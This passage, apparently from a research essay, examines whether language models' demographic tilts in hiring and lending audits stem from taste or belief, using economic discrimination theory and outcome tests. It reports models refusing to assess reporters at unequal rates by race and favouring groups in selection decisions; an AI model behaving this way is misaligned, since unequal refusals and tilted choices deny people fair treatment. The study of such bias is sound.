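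A second experiment also found unequal returns, but in a different pattern. Hoffmann and colleagues built 10,800 freelancer profiles from every combination of a set of attributes and had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, score each against 16 project descriptions. For software developers, a female or Arabic-sounding name changed the average score by 0.002 points or less on a ten-point scale. Having too little experience lowered the score by 2.25 points for a man with a European name, and by 0.07 points less for a man with an Arabic one. Having no reputation on the platform lowered the score by 0.07 points more for the man with the Arabic name. Inexperience also lowered women's scores less than men's, so extra experience was worth slightly less to women, the opposite of the result in the 177 occupations. In Chupilkin's hiring ratings, the effects of gender, race and a degree simply add up,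 so returns hardly differ between groups.

### The group terms at zero years of education

In the regression with these interactions, the separate terms for group membership are −0.008 for women and +0.026 for Black candidates, neither distinguishable from zero. These estimates do not establish that the models favour the two groups only by rewarding their qualifications more, with no general preference for either.

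Those terms apply only to a candidate for whom every interacted variable is zero. Wang and colleagues enter education in years, so this is someone with no schooling at all, and with no work experience or technology skills either. No such person appears in the audit, where every candidate has at least finished high school. Suppose we count education from the end of 12 years of school instead. The model's predictions stay exactly the same, but the term for women becomes

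$$-0.008 + 12 \times 0.0056 \approx +0.06.$$

For Black candidates it becomes about +0.055, and for disabled candidates it moves from −0.128 to about −0.06. We can't tell whether a model has a constant preference from a number that changes with the starting point of a scale. Even at zero years of education, the margin of error for women runs from about −0.08 to +0.07, so women could still have a constant advantage more than half as large as their average one.

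### When the work history is missing

When a signal about a person is removed, a language model that relies on beliefs about groups should rely on them more. In the Phelps model with several signals, removing one raises the weights on the group's mean and on all the remaining signals by the same factor. The effect of a constant taste should not change, provided that the language model's choices become neither more nor less random.

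The 177-occupation audit includes a version of this test because some candidates have never worked, and their résumés contain no information about general skills. The table compares the tuned models' coefficients for candidates with and without a work history.

| Attribute | With work history | Without work history | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education, per year | 0.133 | 0.228 | 1.7 |
| Grade average, per standard deviation | 0.477 | 0.917 | 1.9 |
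| Technology skills | 0.494 | 0.532 | 1.1 |
| Female | +0.136 | +0.096 | 0.7 |
| Black | +0.094 | +0.075 | 0.8 |
| Disabled | −0.072 | −0.121 | 1.7 |

When the record is thin, the tuned models still pick women 10 per cent more often than men, and Black candidates 8 per cent more often than white ones. These bonuses are smaller than with a fuller record, though for Black candidates the reduction is within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues describe the change in the last three rows as an additional penalty on all three groups, and compare it to human evaluators who expect less of marginalised groups when information is incomplete. That reading doesn't fit the totals for women and Black candidates, because a model that simply expected less of them would pick them less often than men or white candidates.

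The disability penalty, by contrast, grows by a factor of about 1.7, close to the factors for education and grades, as a belief that disabled people are less able on average would produce. The margin of error, very roughly 1.3 to 2.1, excludes the factor of 1 that a constant taste implies. The fit is imperfect because the weight on technology skills barely changes, but this is still the best evidence in the audit that one of the three tilts works through a belief.

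The shrinking bonus for women fits a correction for harsh judges, since candidates without work histories have had no managers to judge them, and the remaining 0.096 could reflect a similar correction for education. It also fits a taste that grows with qualifications, but not a constant taste or a belief that women are abler on average. However, the result may largely repeat the returns test. Women gain an extra 0.021 for each year of experience, so having about two years' less experience would cause the drop of 0.040, and the regression for missing work histories does not control for this extra gain. The same explanation fails for disability, where the penalty grows slightly with experience and should therefore have been smaller for people with none.

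The design also has a flaw. A résumé without a work section hides the applicant's skills and shows that they have never had a job, which by itself lowers the log odds of selection by 3.64. A model might respond to this differently for each group, for instance by inferring that a disability had kept someone out of work. A cleaner test would keep the job titles and dates and delete only the descriptions.

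### Asking for the belief

A more direct approach is to ask evaluators what they believe. If they answer sincerely, researchers can combine their stated beliefs with their choices to infer the threshold they apply to each group, and from that their taste. Researchers also need data on actual performance to know whether the beliefs are accurate. Bohren and colleagues worried that employers might invent beliefs to justify the wages they had already offered, so they paid half of the employers for accurate answers. The two halves reported nearly identical beliefs.

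There is no equivalent check for a language model. Tuning affects what a model writes about groups as much as whom it picks, and a model trained to avoid generalising about race may produce text that denies any difference between groups while its choices imply one. The answer also depends on how the question is posed. In the experiment by Keita and colleagues, models estimated higher salaries for male versions of a résumé, but their job recommendations for men leaned only slightly towards management. No single answer of this sort can therefore be treated as the model's belief about ability.

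Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, show how misleading an elicited belief can be. In their game, someone draws a coloured chip from one of two urns, and a model must work out which one. Another participant draws from the same urn and reports the colour, truthfully 80 per cent of the time. The model does not know this rate and must estimate the reporter's reliability, where 0.5 means the report is uninformative. The researchers tested ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, changing only the description of the reporter.

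The models often refused to assess the reporter and answered 0.5, more often for some groups than for others. In the most extreme configuration, the refusal rate was 46 per cent for reporters described as Black and 9 per cent for those described as white. When the models did assess the reporter, they trusted Black reporters slightly more. If, for illustration, the assessed reliability were 0.72 for Black reporters and 0.70 for white ones, those refusal rates would make average trust 0.62 and 0.68. A researcher who averaged all the answers would find a belief unfavourable to Black reporters, while one who dropped the refusals would find a slightly favourable one.

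Measuring a model's internal state may make it possible to bypass its stated beliefs. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) recorded the internal activity of three small tuned models on sentences typical of experts and of novices, and took the average difference between the two as a direction that represents competence. Pushing the models along this direction changed their decisions about 111 résumés for an IT job. In Gemma 2 9B, pushing towards "novice" lowered the hiring rate from 78 to 53 per cent. Names that signalled race and gender shifted candidates' positions along this direction, even though hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups.

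A belief about competence could therefore exist without producing a tilt. But the competence measure does not always reflect what drives a decision. In Llama 3 8B, the candidates the model rejected often scored higher on competence than those it accepted. In a related task, users described themselves and asked work questions. Naming a relevant occupation generally narrowed the gaps between demographic groups in two of the models, as better information should, but often widened them in Gemma 2 9B.

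### Watching the tilt as performance is revealed

As employers learn about a worker, their beliefs about the worker's group should matter less. Joseph Altonji and Charles Pierret tested this in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination* (2001), using a survey of young American men that included an aptitude score employers generally could not see. If employers first judge workers by easily visible facts, those facts should affect pay less over a career, and the aptitude score should affect it more as employers discover what the score measures. Schooling and the aptitude score followed this pattern, but race did not, and Altonji and Pierret found little evidence that employers had used race to predict productivity.

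As performance becomes known, the effect of group membership on decisions should persist if it comes from a constant taste but fade if it comes from a belief about average ability, whether true or false. A correction for harsh judges should also fade, but only if the performance measure does not depend on those judges. The test also fails when employers learn only about the people they hire. In the Toma City game, for example, a false belief could last because the model stopped trying the alternatives.

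Arnold and colleagues ran a version without that problem. Over twelve rounds, they scored the trust that five of the model configurations placed in each reporter, and revealed after every round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, Black and white reporters with identical records received almost the same trust, with a gap below 0.02 in four of the five configurations. Claude Opus, from Anthropic, favoured the Black reporter at first, then corrected this in response to the record. These models evidently revise their expectations about groups to fit the evidence when the task rewards accuracy. But the game measures only how much a model believes each reporter, so it cannot detect a taste. A model could learn that two people are equally reliable and still prefer to hire one of them.

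### Comparing evaluators who read the same files

A further test requires no data on beliefs or performance. Deb and Renou (2021) consider several evaluators who see the same information and share the same beliefs, but differ in how sure they must be to accept someone. The stricter of two employers should never accept a candidate the more lenient one rejects. In their example, two employers violate this condition when considering the same three men and three women. Both would interview Man 1 and Woman 3, and neither would interview Man 3 or Woman 1, but only Employer 1 would interview Man 2, and only Employer 2 would interview Woman 2.

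The decisions on Man 2 imply that Employer 2 is stricter, and those on Woman 2 imply that Employer 1 is. These can't both be true if each employer has a single threshold. The pattern makes sense if at least one employer applies different thresholds to men and women, which is a taste.

Researchers could easily run this test on language models by giving several of them the same thousands of files. The assumption of shared beliefs is hard to defend, though, because models trained on different data may draw different conclusions from the same résumé. Random variation in choices would also produce some contradictions. Finally, Deb and Renou's method detects only differences between evaluators. Two models that favour women to the same degree can pass the test, and all 20 tuned models in the largest audit lean the same way.

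### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Language models allow a cleaner experiment than any of these. A researcher can change one word in a file and repeat the question without the first version affecting the second answer. Answers can also be very stable. Hoffmann and colleagues scored each of 172,800 combinations of profile and project three times, and the scores varied for only 2.48 per cent of them. Above all, the researcher writes all the information the model receives about a candidate and can decide what is true.

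A test could ask the model to choose between candidates for a warehouse job in which all that matters is how many parcels a worker sorts correctly. Each file says whether the candidate is a man or a woman and gives the results of one, four or sixteen trial shifts. In half the files a machine counts the parcels, and in the other half a supervisor rates the shift. Some prompts add that men and women have sorted equally well in the past. In a final version, the files state exactly how many parcels each candidate will sort over the next year and that nothing else about them affects the employer. In separate conversations, the model predicts each candidate's output without choosing anyone. If the model favours women, explanations based on tastes and on beliefs predict different results across these versions.

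| Condition | Taste for women | Belief that women are abler | Belief that supervisors mark women down |
|---|---|---|---|
| More machine counts | tilt levels off above zero | tilt shrinks towards zero | no tilt |
| More supervisor ratings | tilt levels off above zero | tilt shrinks towards zero | tilt persists |
| Told that the groups perform equally | tilt unchanged | tilt disappears | tilt persists with supervisor ratings |
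| Exact future output stated | tilt persists | tilt disappears | tilt disappears |
| Output predicted in a separate conversation | equal | higher for women | higher for women with supervisor ratings only |

The row with exact output also rules out a stubborn belief, which would otherwise be indistinguishable from a taste, because it leaves the model nothing to guess about the candidates' work. This holds only if the model accepts the stated figures. The researcher can check this by asking it to calculate how much each candidate would earn the employer.

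Overcorrection has no column because it is a claim about where a lean comes from. To test it, the researcher would run every condition on a base model and on each stage of tuning, and check whether a lean towards men on these files turns into a lean towards women. If it does, and the tuned model still favours women when exact output is known, tuning has instilled a taste. The researcher could measure the strength of that taste by raising the man's stated output until the model chooses the man and the woman equally often.

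## Hiring thresholds, noise and outcome tests

An employer who has no preference for either group and believes both are equally able on average may still call back identical applicants at different rates. This happens if the employer accepts only candidates who clear a threshold and ability varies more in one group than in the other. James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised this problem in 1993 as a criticism of correspondence experiments and of audits that send trained testers to apply in person.

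Suppose every candidate has the same résumé, and the part of ability that it leaves out averages 0 in both groups. This unseen part has a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B. Imagine for now that the employer discovers it at an interview and accepts anyone for whom it reaches a threshold *t*. If unseen ability is normally distributed, the acceptance rate is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{\sigma}\right),$$

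where σ is the group's standard deviation and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*.

| Threshold for unseen ability | Group A accepted | Group B accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| −1 | 84.1% | 74.8% |

Group B has more candidates with unusually high unseen ability and also more very weak candidates. A high threshold therefore favours B, because the employer accepts only the unusually able. A low threshold favours the other group, because the employer rejects only the very weak. The employer applies the same rule to everyone in both cases.

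A better résumé works like a lower threshold, because the candidate needs less from the unseen part to be hired. The result of an audit therefore depends on how good the researchers made their invented candidates. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, complains that audits rarely report this. He also shows that unequal spreads can hide real discrimination. Suppose the employer requires 0.5 from A and 0.75 from B. The acceptance rate is then 30.9 per cent for both groups, so an audit would find no discrimination.

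In a correspondence experiment, the employer never learns a candidate's unseen ability. Neumark (2012) points out in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* that employers who see the same file should then all make the same decision, unless they value unseen ability differently or guess at it with random error. Beliefs about the spread of unseen ability can still affect the decision. An employer who interviews anyone with at least a 20 per cent chance of clearing a threshold of 1 would interview every B candidate and no A candidate. But an employer who considers only expected ability, as in the Phelps model, would treat the two groups alike.

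### Spread and noise in a model's choices

A model that treated women's ability as more variable than men's would favour women when selecting a few outstanding candidates and disfavour them when screening out unsuitable ones. That assumption can't easily explain the preference for women in the 177-occupation audit by Wang and colleagues, where the model chooses between two people. If their résumés are equally good, each is equally likely to be the better candidate, however much ability varies among women or men. A model that chose whoever was more likely to be better would therefore choose the woman half the time, but the tuned models chose her about 53 per cent of the time. The difference in variability would matter if the model instead chose the candidate more likely to be exceptional, as it might if told to accept only the top 10 per cent.

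Random variation in answers can imitate a belief about spread. If a model's yes-or-no answers are more erratic for one group, perhaps because its names are rarer in the training text, that group's acceptance rates will lie closer to 50 per cent, as B's do in the table. (JobFair looked for a difference in how widely men's and women's results varied, and found none in its ten models.)

### Neumark's correction

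Neumark solves this by varying the quality of the résumés. A better résumé raises the acceptance rate less when unseen ability varies more, so the size of the increase in each group can show how much unseen ability varies there. The table uses the same two groups as before, with a weak résumé 1 point below what A candidates need and a strong one 1 point above. In the last column, the employer also sets a threshold 0.25 higher for B.

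| Résumé | Group A | Group B, same threshold | Group B, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15.9% | 25.2% | 20.2% |
| Strong | 84.1% | 74.8% | 69.1% |

We can recover the spread by converting each rate to its position on a standard normal curve. The better résumé moves group A from −1 to +1, a rise of 2. Under the same threshold, it moves B from −0.67 to +0.67, a rise of 1.33. The effect is 1.5 times as large for A, so B's spread must be 1.5 times A's. Multiplying B's positions by 1.5 gives −1 and +1, the same as A's, so the apparent discrimination disappears.

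In the last column, B's positions are −0.83 and +0.5, which become −1.25 and +0.75 after the same multiplication. Both are 0.25 below A's, so the correction recovers the penalty. Comparing the weak résumés without the correction would have suggested that the employer favoured B.

In general, let *x* be the quality of the résumé, β its effect, *c* the threshold, and γ the employer's adjustment for members of B, which is negative if it is a penalty. The acceptance rates are

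$$P_A = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta x-c}{\sigma_A}\right), \qquad P_B = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta x+\gamma-c}{\sigma_B}\right).$$

Only relative spreads matter, so σ_A can be set to 1. The effect of *x* in group A then gives β, and its effect in group B gives β/σ_B. Dividing the first effect by the second gives σ_B, and the remaining gap then gives γ. This method requires résumés that vary in quality.

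The correction assumes a threshold rule and normally distributed unseen ability. Most importantly, it assumes that a qualification adds the same amount to perceived productivity in both groups. Researchers can partly check this if the résumés vary in several qualifications. If the groups differ only in the spread of unseen ability, the effect of every qualification should be smaller in one group by the same factor.

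Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out both better and worse résumés, so Neumark could apply the method to their data. A better résumé raised callbacks from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for Black names. Neumark estimated that the qualities not shown on a résumé varied 1.15 to 1.37 times as much for Black applicants. Correcting for this difference raised the estimated penalty for a Black name from about 3 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6, so the original experiment may have understated discrimination. But none of the estimated ratios differs significantly from 1, so the data don't establish that the correction was needed.

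A more basic limit is that the correction cannot separate taste from belief about the groups' average ability, because γ combines the two, as Neumark explains. The method removes only unequal spread as a rival explanation.

Checking several qualifications is still useful for language models. In Wang and colleagues' tuned models, the return to general skill is about 1.7 times as high for a white, non-disabled woman as for a similar man, but the returns to grades and experience differ little or not at all. A difference in spread would change all three returns by the same factor, so it is a poor explanation for women's higher return to skill.

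### Varying quality and selectivity in a model audit

Researchers can easily give a model the same candidates at many levels of quality and tell it how selective to be, such as by asking it to accept the best 10, 50 or 90 per cent of a typical applicant pool. If the model believes that ability varies more in one group than in the other, the group it favours should switch between strict and lenient instructions. If it has a constant taste for one group, or believes that group is abler on average, it should favour the same group throughout. Researchers need to tell the model how selective to be before it judges the files, because moving a cut-off along scores it has already given shows how the scores are distributed but little about its beliefs.

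Some audits contain part of this variation. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* reproduces the abstract of a study by Donald Bowen and co-authors, who changed both race and credit score on real loan applications. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants. With credit score as *x*, this design has the variation that Neumark's method needs.

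In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using only names to signal race and gender. They asked the models to rank a mix of candidates from four quality levels and, separately, to give ratings and yes-or-no decisions. None of their 36 planned demographic comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the rate of yes decisions was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black names than for white ones, well within the margin of error.

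The overall rate of yes answers was 56 per cent, though, close to the point where unequal spreads produce no gap. With identical résumés and spreads of 1 and 1.5, the gap would be only about 2 points if A's acceptance rate were 56 per cent, compared with 9 points if it were 16 per cent. Repeating the experiment with strict and lenient instructions would be a stronger test for a difference in spread.

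### Becker's outcome test

Becker suggested testing for discrimination by comparing how accepted candidates later perform. If an employer holds one group to a higher threshold, the people it accepts from that group should perform better than the others it accepts. This outcome test doesn't require researchers to know everything the employer saw. If a model favours women by accepting weaker female candidates, the women it accepts should perform worse than the men.

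The best-known application is to police searches, where prejudice would lower the threshold rather than raise it. If officers search a group on weaker suspicion, they should find drugs less often. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999) analysed 1,590 searches along a Maryland highway between 1995 and 1999. Black drivers made up 63 per cent of those searched, but only 18 per cent of drivers on the road in an earlier count. Yet the police found drugs in 34 per cent of searches of Black drivers and 32 per cent of searches of white drivers. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the data were consistent with no prejudice against Black drivers. The police found drugs in only 11 per cent of searches of Hispanic drivers, which by the same reasoning suggests prejudice against them.

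The comparison of averages works in their model because drivers respond to the risk of being searched. If one type of driver is especially likely to carry drugs, officers search that type more, and fewer of those drivers then carry drugs because it has become riskier. If officers aren't prejudiced, this continues until every type of driver carries drugs at the same rate. Job applicants don't become equally good in response to screening, so the argument doesn't apply to hiring.

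The average can therefore be misleading in hiring. Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and an employer accepts anyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of doing the job well. The last row shows what happens if the employer lowers the threshold for group B to 30 per cent.

| Group and threshold | Applicants with a 90% / 60% / 30% chance | Accepted | Average success rate | Success rate of weakest accepted |
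|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 50% | 40 / 20 / 40 | 60 | 80% | 60% |
| B, 50% | 10 / 50 / 40 | 60 | 65% | 60% |
| B, 30% | 10 / 50 / 40 | 100 | 51% | 30% |

The threshold is the same in the first two rows, but comparing averages would suggest that the employer favours B. A's average is higher only because more of its accepted candidates were far above the threshold. The marginal candidates, who only just got in, show where the threshold is. A's and B's marginal candidates succeed equally often when the threshold is equal, and B's do worse when the employer lowers it for B.

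Economists call this problem inframarginality. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives the example of a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying, yet has repayment rates of 71 per cent in one group and 64 per cent in the other. The problem also occurs in practice. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) estimated thresholds and risk distributions together for 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, and found that the ordinary outcome test could give misleading results.

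Marginal candidates are easier to find when some decision makers are stricter than others. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) uses differences between lenient and strict recruiters to study applicants whom only the lenient ones would interview. Among these applicants, it compares the hiring outcomes of those a machine-learning system scored high with those it scored low. The system is not a language model, but the same method could test one.

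Gaebler and Goel offer a simpler test that combines acceptance and success rates. If a group has both a lower acceptance rate and a higher success rate among its accepted members, it faces a higher threshold. This holds if the groups' distributions meet a condition, which is roughly that success is about as hard to predict in one group as in the other. Otherwise, the combined test can also fail. In their counterexample, the groups again differ in spread, so a bank with a single threshold lends to 38 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other, and the first group repays more often, 67 per cent against 62.

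### An audit with real applicants

Both the outcome test and its refinements require data on how candidates performed. No such data exists for invented candidates, and real application files help only if someone recorded how the applicants later performed.

For *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used a public records request to obtain 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview, which they transcribed. Of these applicants, 67 per cent were women and 45 per cent were Black. The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups, by changing names, pronouns and other details. The models summarised each candidate's qualifications and then gave a hiring recommendation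 from 1 to 5.

Across eleven models current in July 2024, women scored slightly higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally scored slightly higher than white ones. According to Gaebler and colleagues, if an employer hired everyone above a given score, hiring rates would differ between groups by a few percentage points, with the largest differences at the highest cut-offs. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, added anti-discrimination guidance or moved the job to a mostly white district. These files indicated race mainly through names, so a model can favour Black candidates without an explicit racial label.

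The researchers also had GPT-3.5 rate the original applications. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to get the top score, less likely to get at least a 4, and almost equally likely to get at least a 3. Unequal spreads in the groups' scores or real differences between the applicants could explain this reversal, and the estimates are imprecise. Only comparing the altered versions can show whether the demographic details caused a gap.

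Gaebler and colleagues did not assess how well the ratings reflected qualifications, though they noted from informal inspection that the highest-rated applicants tended to have more experience and more polished answers. They also had no data on later performance, so their analysis can't show whether the extra points for women made the ratings more accurate or less.

### What performance data would add

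If a model favours women because they do perform better than men with the same record, it is applying one threshold to expected performance, and the women and men it only just accepts should perform equally well. If it has a taste for women, or falsely believes that they are abler, these marginal women should perform worse than the marginal men. Outcomes can therefore distinguish an accurate belief from a false one, which choices alone never can, but they can't distinguish a false belief from a taste. If the model's penalty on disabled candidates has no basis in performance, the disabled candidates it only just accepts should perform better than other marginal candidates.

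Outcome data would also help show whether tuning overcorrects. If marginal women outperformed marginal men under a base model but underperformed them under its tuned version, tuning would have moved the threshold too far. If the gap instead disappeared after tuning, the model's predictions would have become fairer in Becker's sense, even if the tuned model still favoured a woman over a man with an identical file.

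An employer's records are hard to use for this purpose because they cover only the people it hired. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a paper on auditing LinkedIn's algorithms, includes this limit in its hiring example. If a language model picks someone the employer turned down, nobody knows how that person would have performed. The experiment by Bohren and colleagues avoids the problem because all 589 workers took the same maths test, whether or not they were hired. Researchers could show a language model the workers' profiles, have it choose whom to hire, and compare the scores of the men and women who only just met its hiring threshold.

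They would need many more workers, however. Wang and colleagues' tuned models give women an advantage worth less than three months of experience, so any difference in performance at the margin is probably small. By a standard calculation, they would need about 9,800 marginal candidates in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of two percentage points in success rates near 50 per cent. With 400 in each group, roughly the size of the Texas sample if every applicant were marginal, the gap would have to be about ten points for the same chance of detection.

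## What theories of human discrimination leave out

The tests described so far treat a language model as if it were an employer who applies one rule in every decision. That may be the wrong picture. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, remarks that most audits report tilts without a theory of how they arise. One argument holds that theories about people cannot fill the gap:

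1. Theories of taste and belief describe one decision-maker with a stable aim.
2. A model's tilt changes with details that have nothing to do with liking a group or estimating someone's ability.
3. Explaining the tilt therefore takes something that these theories lack.

Neither premise is true as stated. Economists also have theories in which people's aims shift with the comparison they face, and several of the details do matter to a taste or a belief. Something is still left to explain, but less than the argument suggests.

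### People without a stable aim

In the models of Becker and Phelps, an employer attaches a value to each candidate and picks the one with the highest value. A dislike of the candidate's group or a guess about ability may lower that value, but the rival candidate has no effect on it. Such an employer therefore never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

*Implicit Preferences* (Cunningham and de Quidt, 2022) describes a hiring manager whose choices form a cycle. The candidates differ in gender and hold either an MBA or a PhD. The manager picks the woman when the degrees match and the man when they don't. A woman with an MBA therefore beats a man with an MBA, who beats a woman with a PhD, who beats a man with a PhD, who beats the woman with the MBA. No fixed values for the candidates could produce this cycle. Cunningham and de Quidt interpret it as an explicit preference for women combined with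 an implicit preference for men. They assume that an implicit preference has more influence when the candidates also differ in other respects, which they call dilution.

Formally, the value of a candidate *x* next to a rival *z* is

$$u(x,z) = v(x) + \sum_i x_i\,\kappa_i\,\theta_i(x,z).$$

Here *v*(*x*) is the explicit value. For each attribute *i*, such as gender, *x*ᵢ is 1 or −1, κᵢ is the direction of the implicit preference (or 0 if there is none), and θᵢ is its strength in that comparison. Suppose the explicit preference gives a woman a 2-point lead over a man, and the implicit preference subtracts 1 point when their degrees match and 3 when they differ. She then beats a man with the same degree by 1 point and loses to a man with the other degree by 1 point.

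Several kinds of manager would behave like this. One follows a rule against choosing a man over an equally qualified woman, but the rule doesn't apply when their qualifications differ. Another prefers men but wants to look fair, and so favors them only when other differences between the candidates could explain the choice. A third has an unconscious good feeling about men and can discount it only when gender is the sole difference, because otherwise the feeling might come from something relevant.

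A theory of human discrimination therefore does not have to assume a stable aim. But an implicit preference still follows a pattern, so it could explain a model's shifting demographic preferences only if the shifts matched that pattern.

### Good outcomes and bad ones

In a January 2026 report for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado had 20 models choose between two people in 24 scenarios. The chosen person gained something in half of the scenarios, such as a promotion, a mortgage or asylum, and lost out in the rest, such as through a layoff, an eviction or deportation. Each person came with a document, such as a manager's assessment, and each pair appeared twice, with the genders swapped the second time. The models picked women in 56.4 per cent of the favourable decisions and 48.7 per cent of the unfavourable ones.

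An employer who favours women should pick them less often for layoffs, so the change of direction is no surprise. The change of size is. In log odds, the effect falls from +0.257 to −0.052, about a fifth as large. One way to account for this is to split it into a tendency *g* to name the woman whatever the question, and a tendency *f* to give women the better outcome:

$$g + f = 0.257, \qquad g - f = -0.052.$$

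This gives *g* ≈ 0.10 and *f* ≈ 0.15. A taste for women or a high opinion of them would explain *f*. Neither would explain *g*, because neither is a reason to lay women off.

But there may be no such tendency to name women. The order of the candidates also had little or no effect in the unfavourable decisions, while the first-listed person was chosen in 57.2 per cent of the favourable ones. The effects of gender and order would both shrink if the documents in the unfavourable scenarios differed more clearly in what mattered, because fewer decisions would be close. The models could therefore give gender the same weight in both kinds of decision and still produce this pattern. This explanation could be tested with Rozado's data by counting how often the same document was chosen both times when the genders were swapped.

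The range of scenarios in which women were favoured is harder to explain by a belief about ability. Women did significantly better in ten of the twelve favourable scenarios, including the choice of a tenant, a custodial parent and an asylum seeker. The exceptions were medical triage and an organ transplant. No belief about how well women work would explain all ten results, which would require a wider belief about women's character or a taste for choosing women. Most individual models showed no significant difference by ethnicity, though the pooled results showed a very slight disadvantage for white candidates.

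### Side by side or one at a time

In his résumé study, Rozado gave 22 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, a job description and two résumés from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9 per cent of the time. All 22 favoured women, including those that reason at length before answering. The preference was somewhat stronger in professions with more women. Adding a line stating each candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9 per cent.

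The models then scored the same résumés one at a time, from 1 to 10. Women's average lead was only 0.09 standard deviations, and no model's gap was significant on its own. But if the scores were compared in pairs, a lead of that size would put the woman ahead roughly 53 per cent of the time, ignoring ties. Nearly half of the tilt in the models' choices may therefore already be present in the individual scores.

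Single scores can also clearly favour one group. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), an experiment set in Japan, found that all five models tested scored women higher than otherwise identical men, four of them significantly. The lead was 0.22 standard deviations of the difference between paired scores. By the same conversion, the woman would score higher almost 59 per cent of the time.

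Comparing people side by side may reverse a model's racial preference instead of enlarging it. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, had 14 models assess requests for charitable aid. The models gave ethnic minority claimants slightly higher priority when they rated requests one at a time, but placed some minority groups lower when they ranked requests together. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal in five newer models tested on hiring, lending and medical triage. In single ratings, the advantage for Black applicants was about half as large as in Lukk's study and not significant after correction. For hiring, they could also rule out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's largest. Their models could declare ties, however, so a reversal might still appear when a model must rank equal candidates.

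Lukk found something like dilution. When models divided $10,000 between requests that differed only in the claimants' names, the racial gap averaged $36. When the requests also differed in content, it averaged $121. This could happen if the models applied a fairness rule only to claimants with equal requests, or if they were trying to look fair. Vohra and Ravikiran's results make the second explanation less convincing. The models they tested always tied applications that differed only in race, but they also always tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties need not reflect special caution about race.

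The largest hiring audit, by Wang and colleagues, can't show whether dilution strengthens the preference for women. It never paired two versions of the same résumé, so all its candidates also differed in qualifications.

### Order, names and wording

A candidate's position in the prompt is unrelated to any taste or belief, but it often affects the choice more than gender does. In Rozado's résumé study, models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5 per cent of the time, an effect twice as large as that of gender in log odds. Newer models can favour the second candidate instead. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four current open-weight models, and all of them picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. When the stronger one came first, two of the models chose the weaker one more than half the time.

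The direction of a model's preference can depend on how good the candidates are. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found that three small, long-superseded models favoured the first of two strong résumés but the second of two weak ones. The researchers know of no such pattern in people. One of the models, Claude 3 Haiku, also chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 64 per cent of direct comparisons, although both names suggest a white American man.

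An order effect can nevertheless exist alongside a stable preference. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model assigns a value of 5 to option A and 5.1 to option B, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. Without randomness, it always picks the first option and so appears indifferent between the two. Adding a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's value reveals the preference for B, which then wins 87.5 per cent of the time when it comes first and 37.5 per cent when it comes second, or 62.5 per cent overall. Audits that swap or randomise the order average out the bonus for position, and audits that use many names can do the same for odd preferences between names. Neither effect shows that the weight on gender is unstable.

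Changing a prompt's wording comes closer to testing whether a model's preferences are stable, and the evidence is mixed. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless changes to a question can alter which of a model's preferences determines its choice, often for no obvious reason. But when Vohra and Ravikiran rephrased their hiring instructions in two ways, the racial contrast did not change. It seemed to reverse at first, but that was because the two groups' names had appeared on different applications.

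Some changes of wording also change the question. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* reports a much larger gap in favour of women when the question was whether to hire a person than when it was whether the person was qualified. Taste-based theories predict this difference, since a taste affects whom an employer wants to hire and not how able the employer thinks they are.

### Company details and unstated reasons

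The best evidence for the second premise comes from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks had models read real résumés with altered names and decide whether to interview each candidate, and every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With no other context, race and gender made almost no difference. They then added the name, location and culture of a real company, taken from its careers page. With details about Meta, the advantage for Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B, and reached 6 to 9 points in three commercial models that answered only yes or no. The advantage disappeared when the commercial models reasoned before answering, and came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 per cent. The gap also depended on the wording of the instruction not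 to discriminate, and reached 15 points in some combinations of model, context and wording.

Some of these details are relevant. A strict cut-off can favour a group that an employer merely believes to be more varied in ability, and a company description gives the model information about the job. Percentage gaps also depend on what share of candidates a model accepts. If it accepts half of them, an 11-point gap corresponds to a difference of 0.44 in log odds. If it accepts about 95 per cent, the same difference in log odds produces a gap of only 2 points. A company description that made a lenient model stricter could therefore reveal an existing preference.

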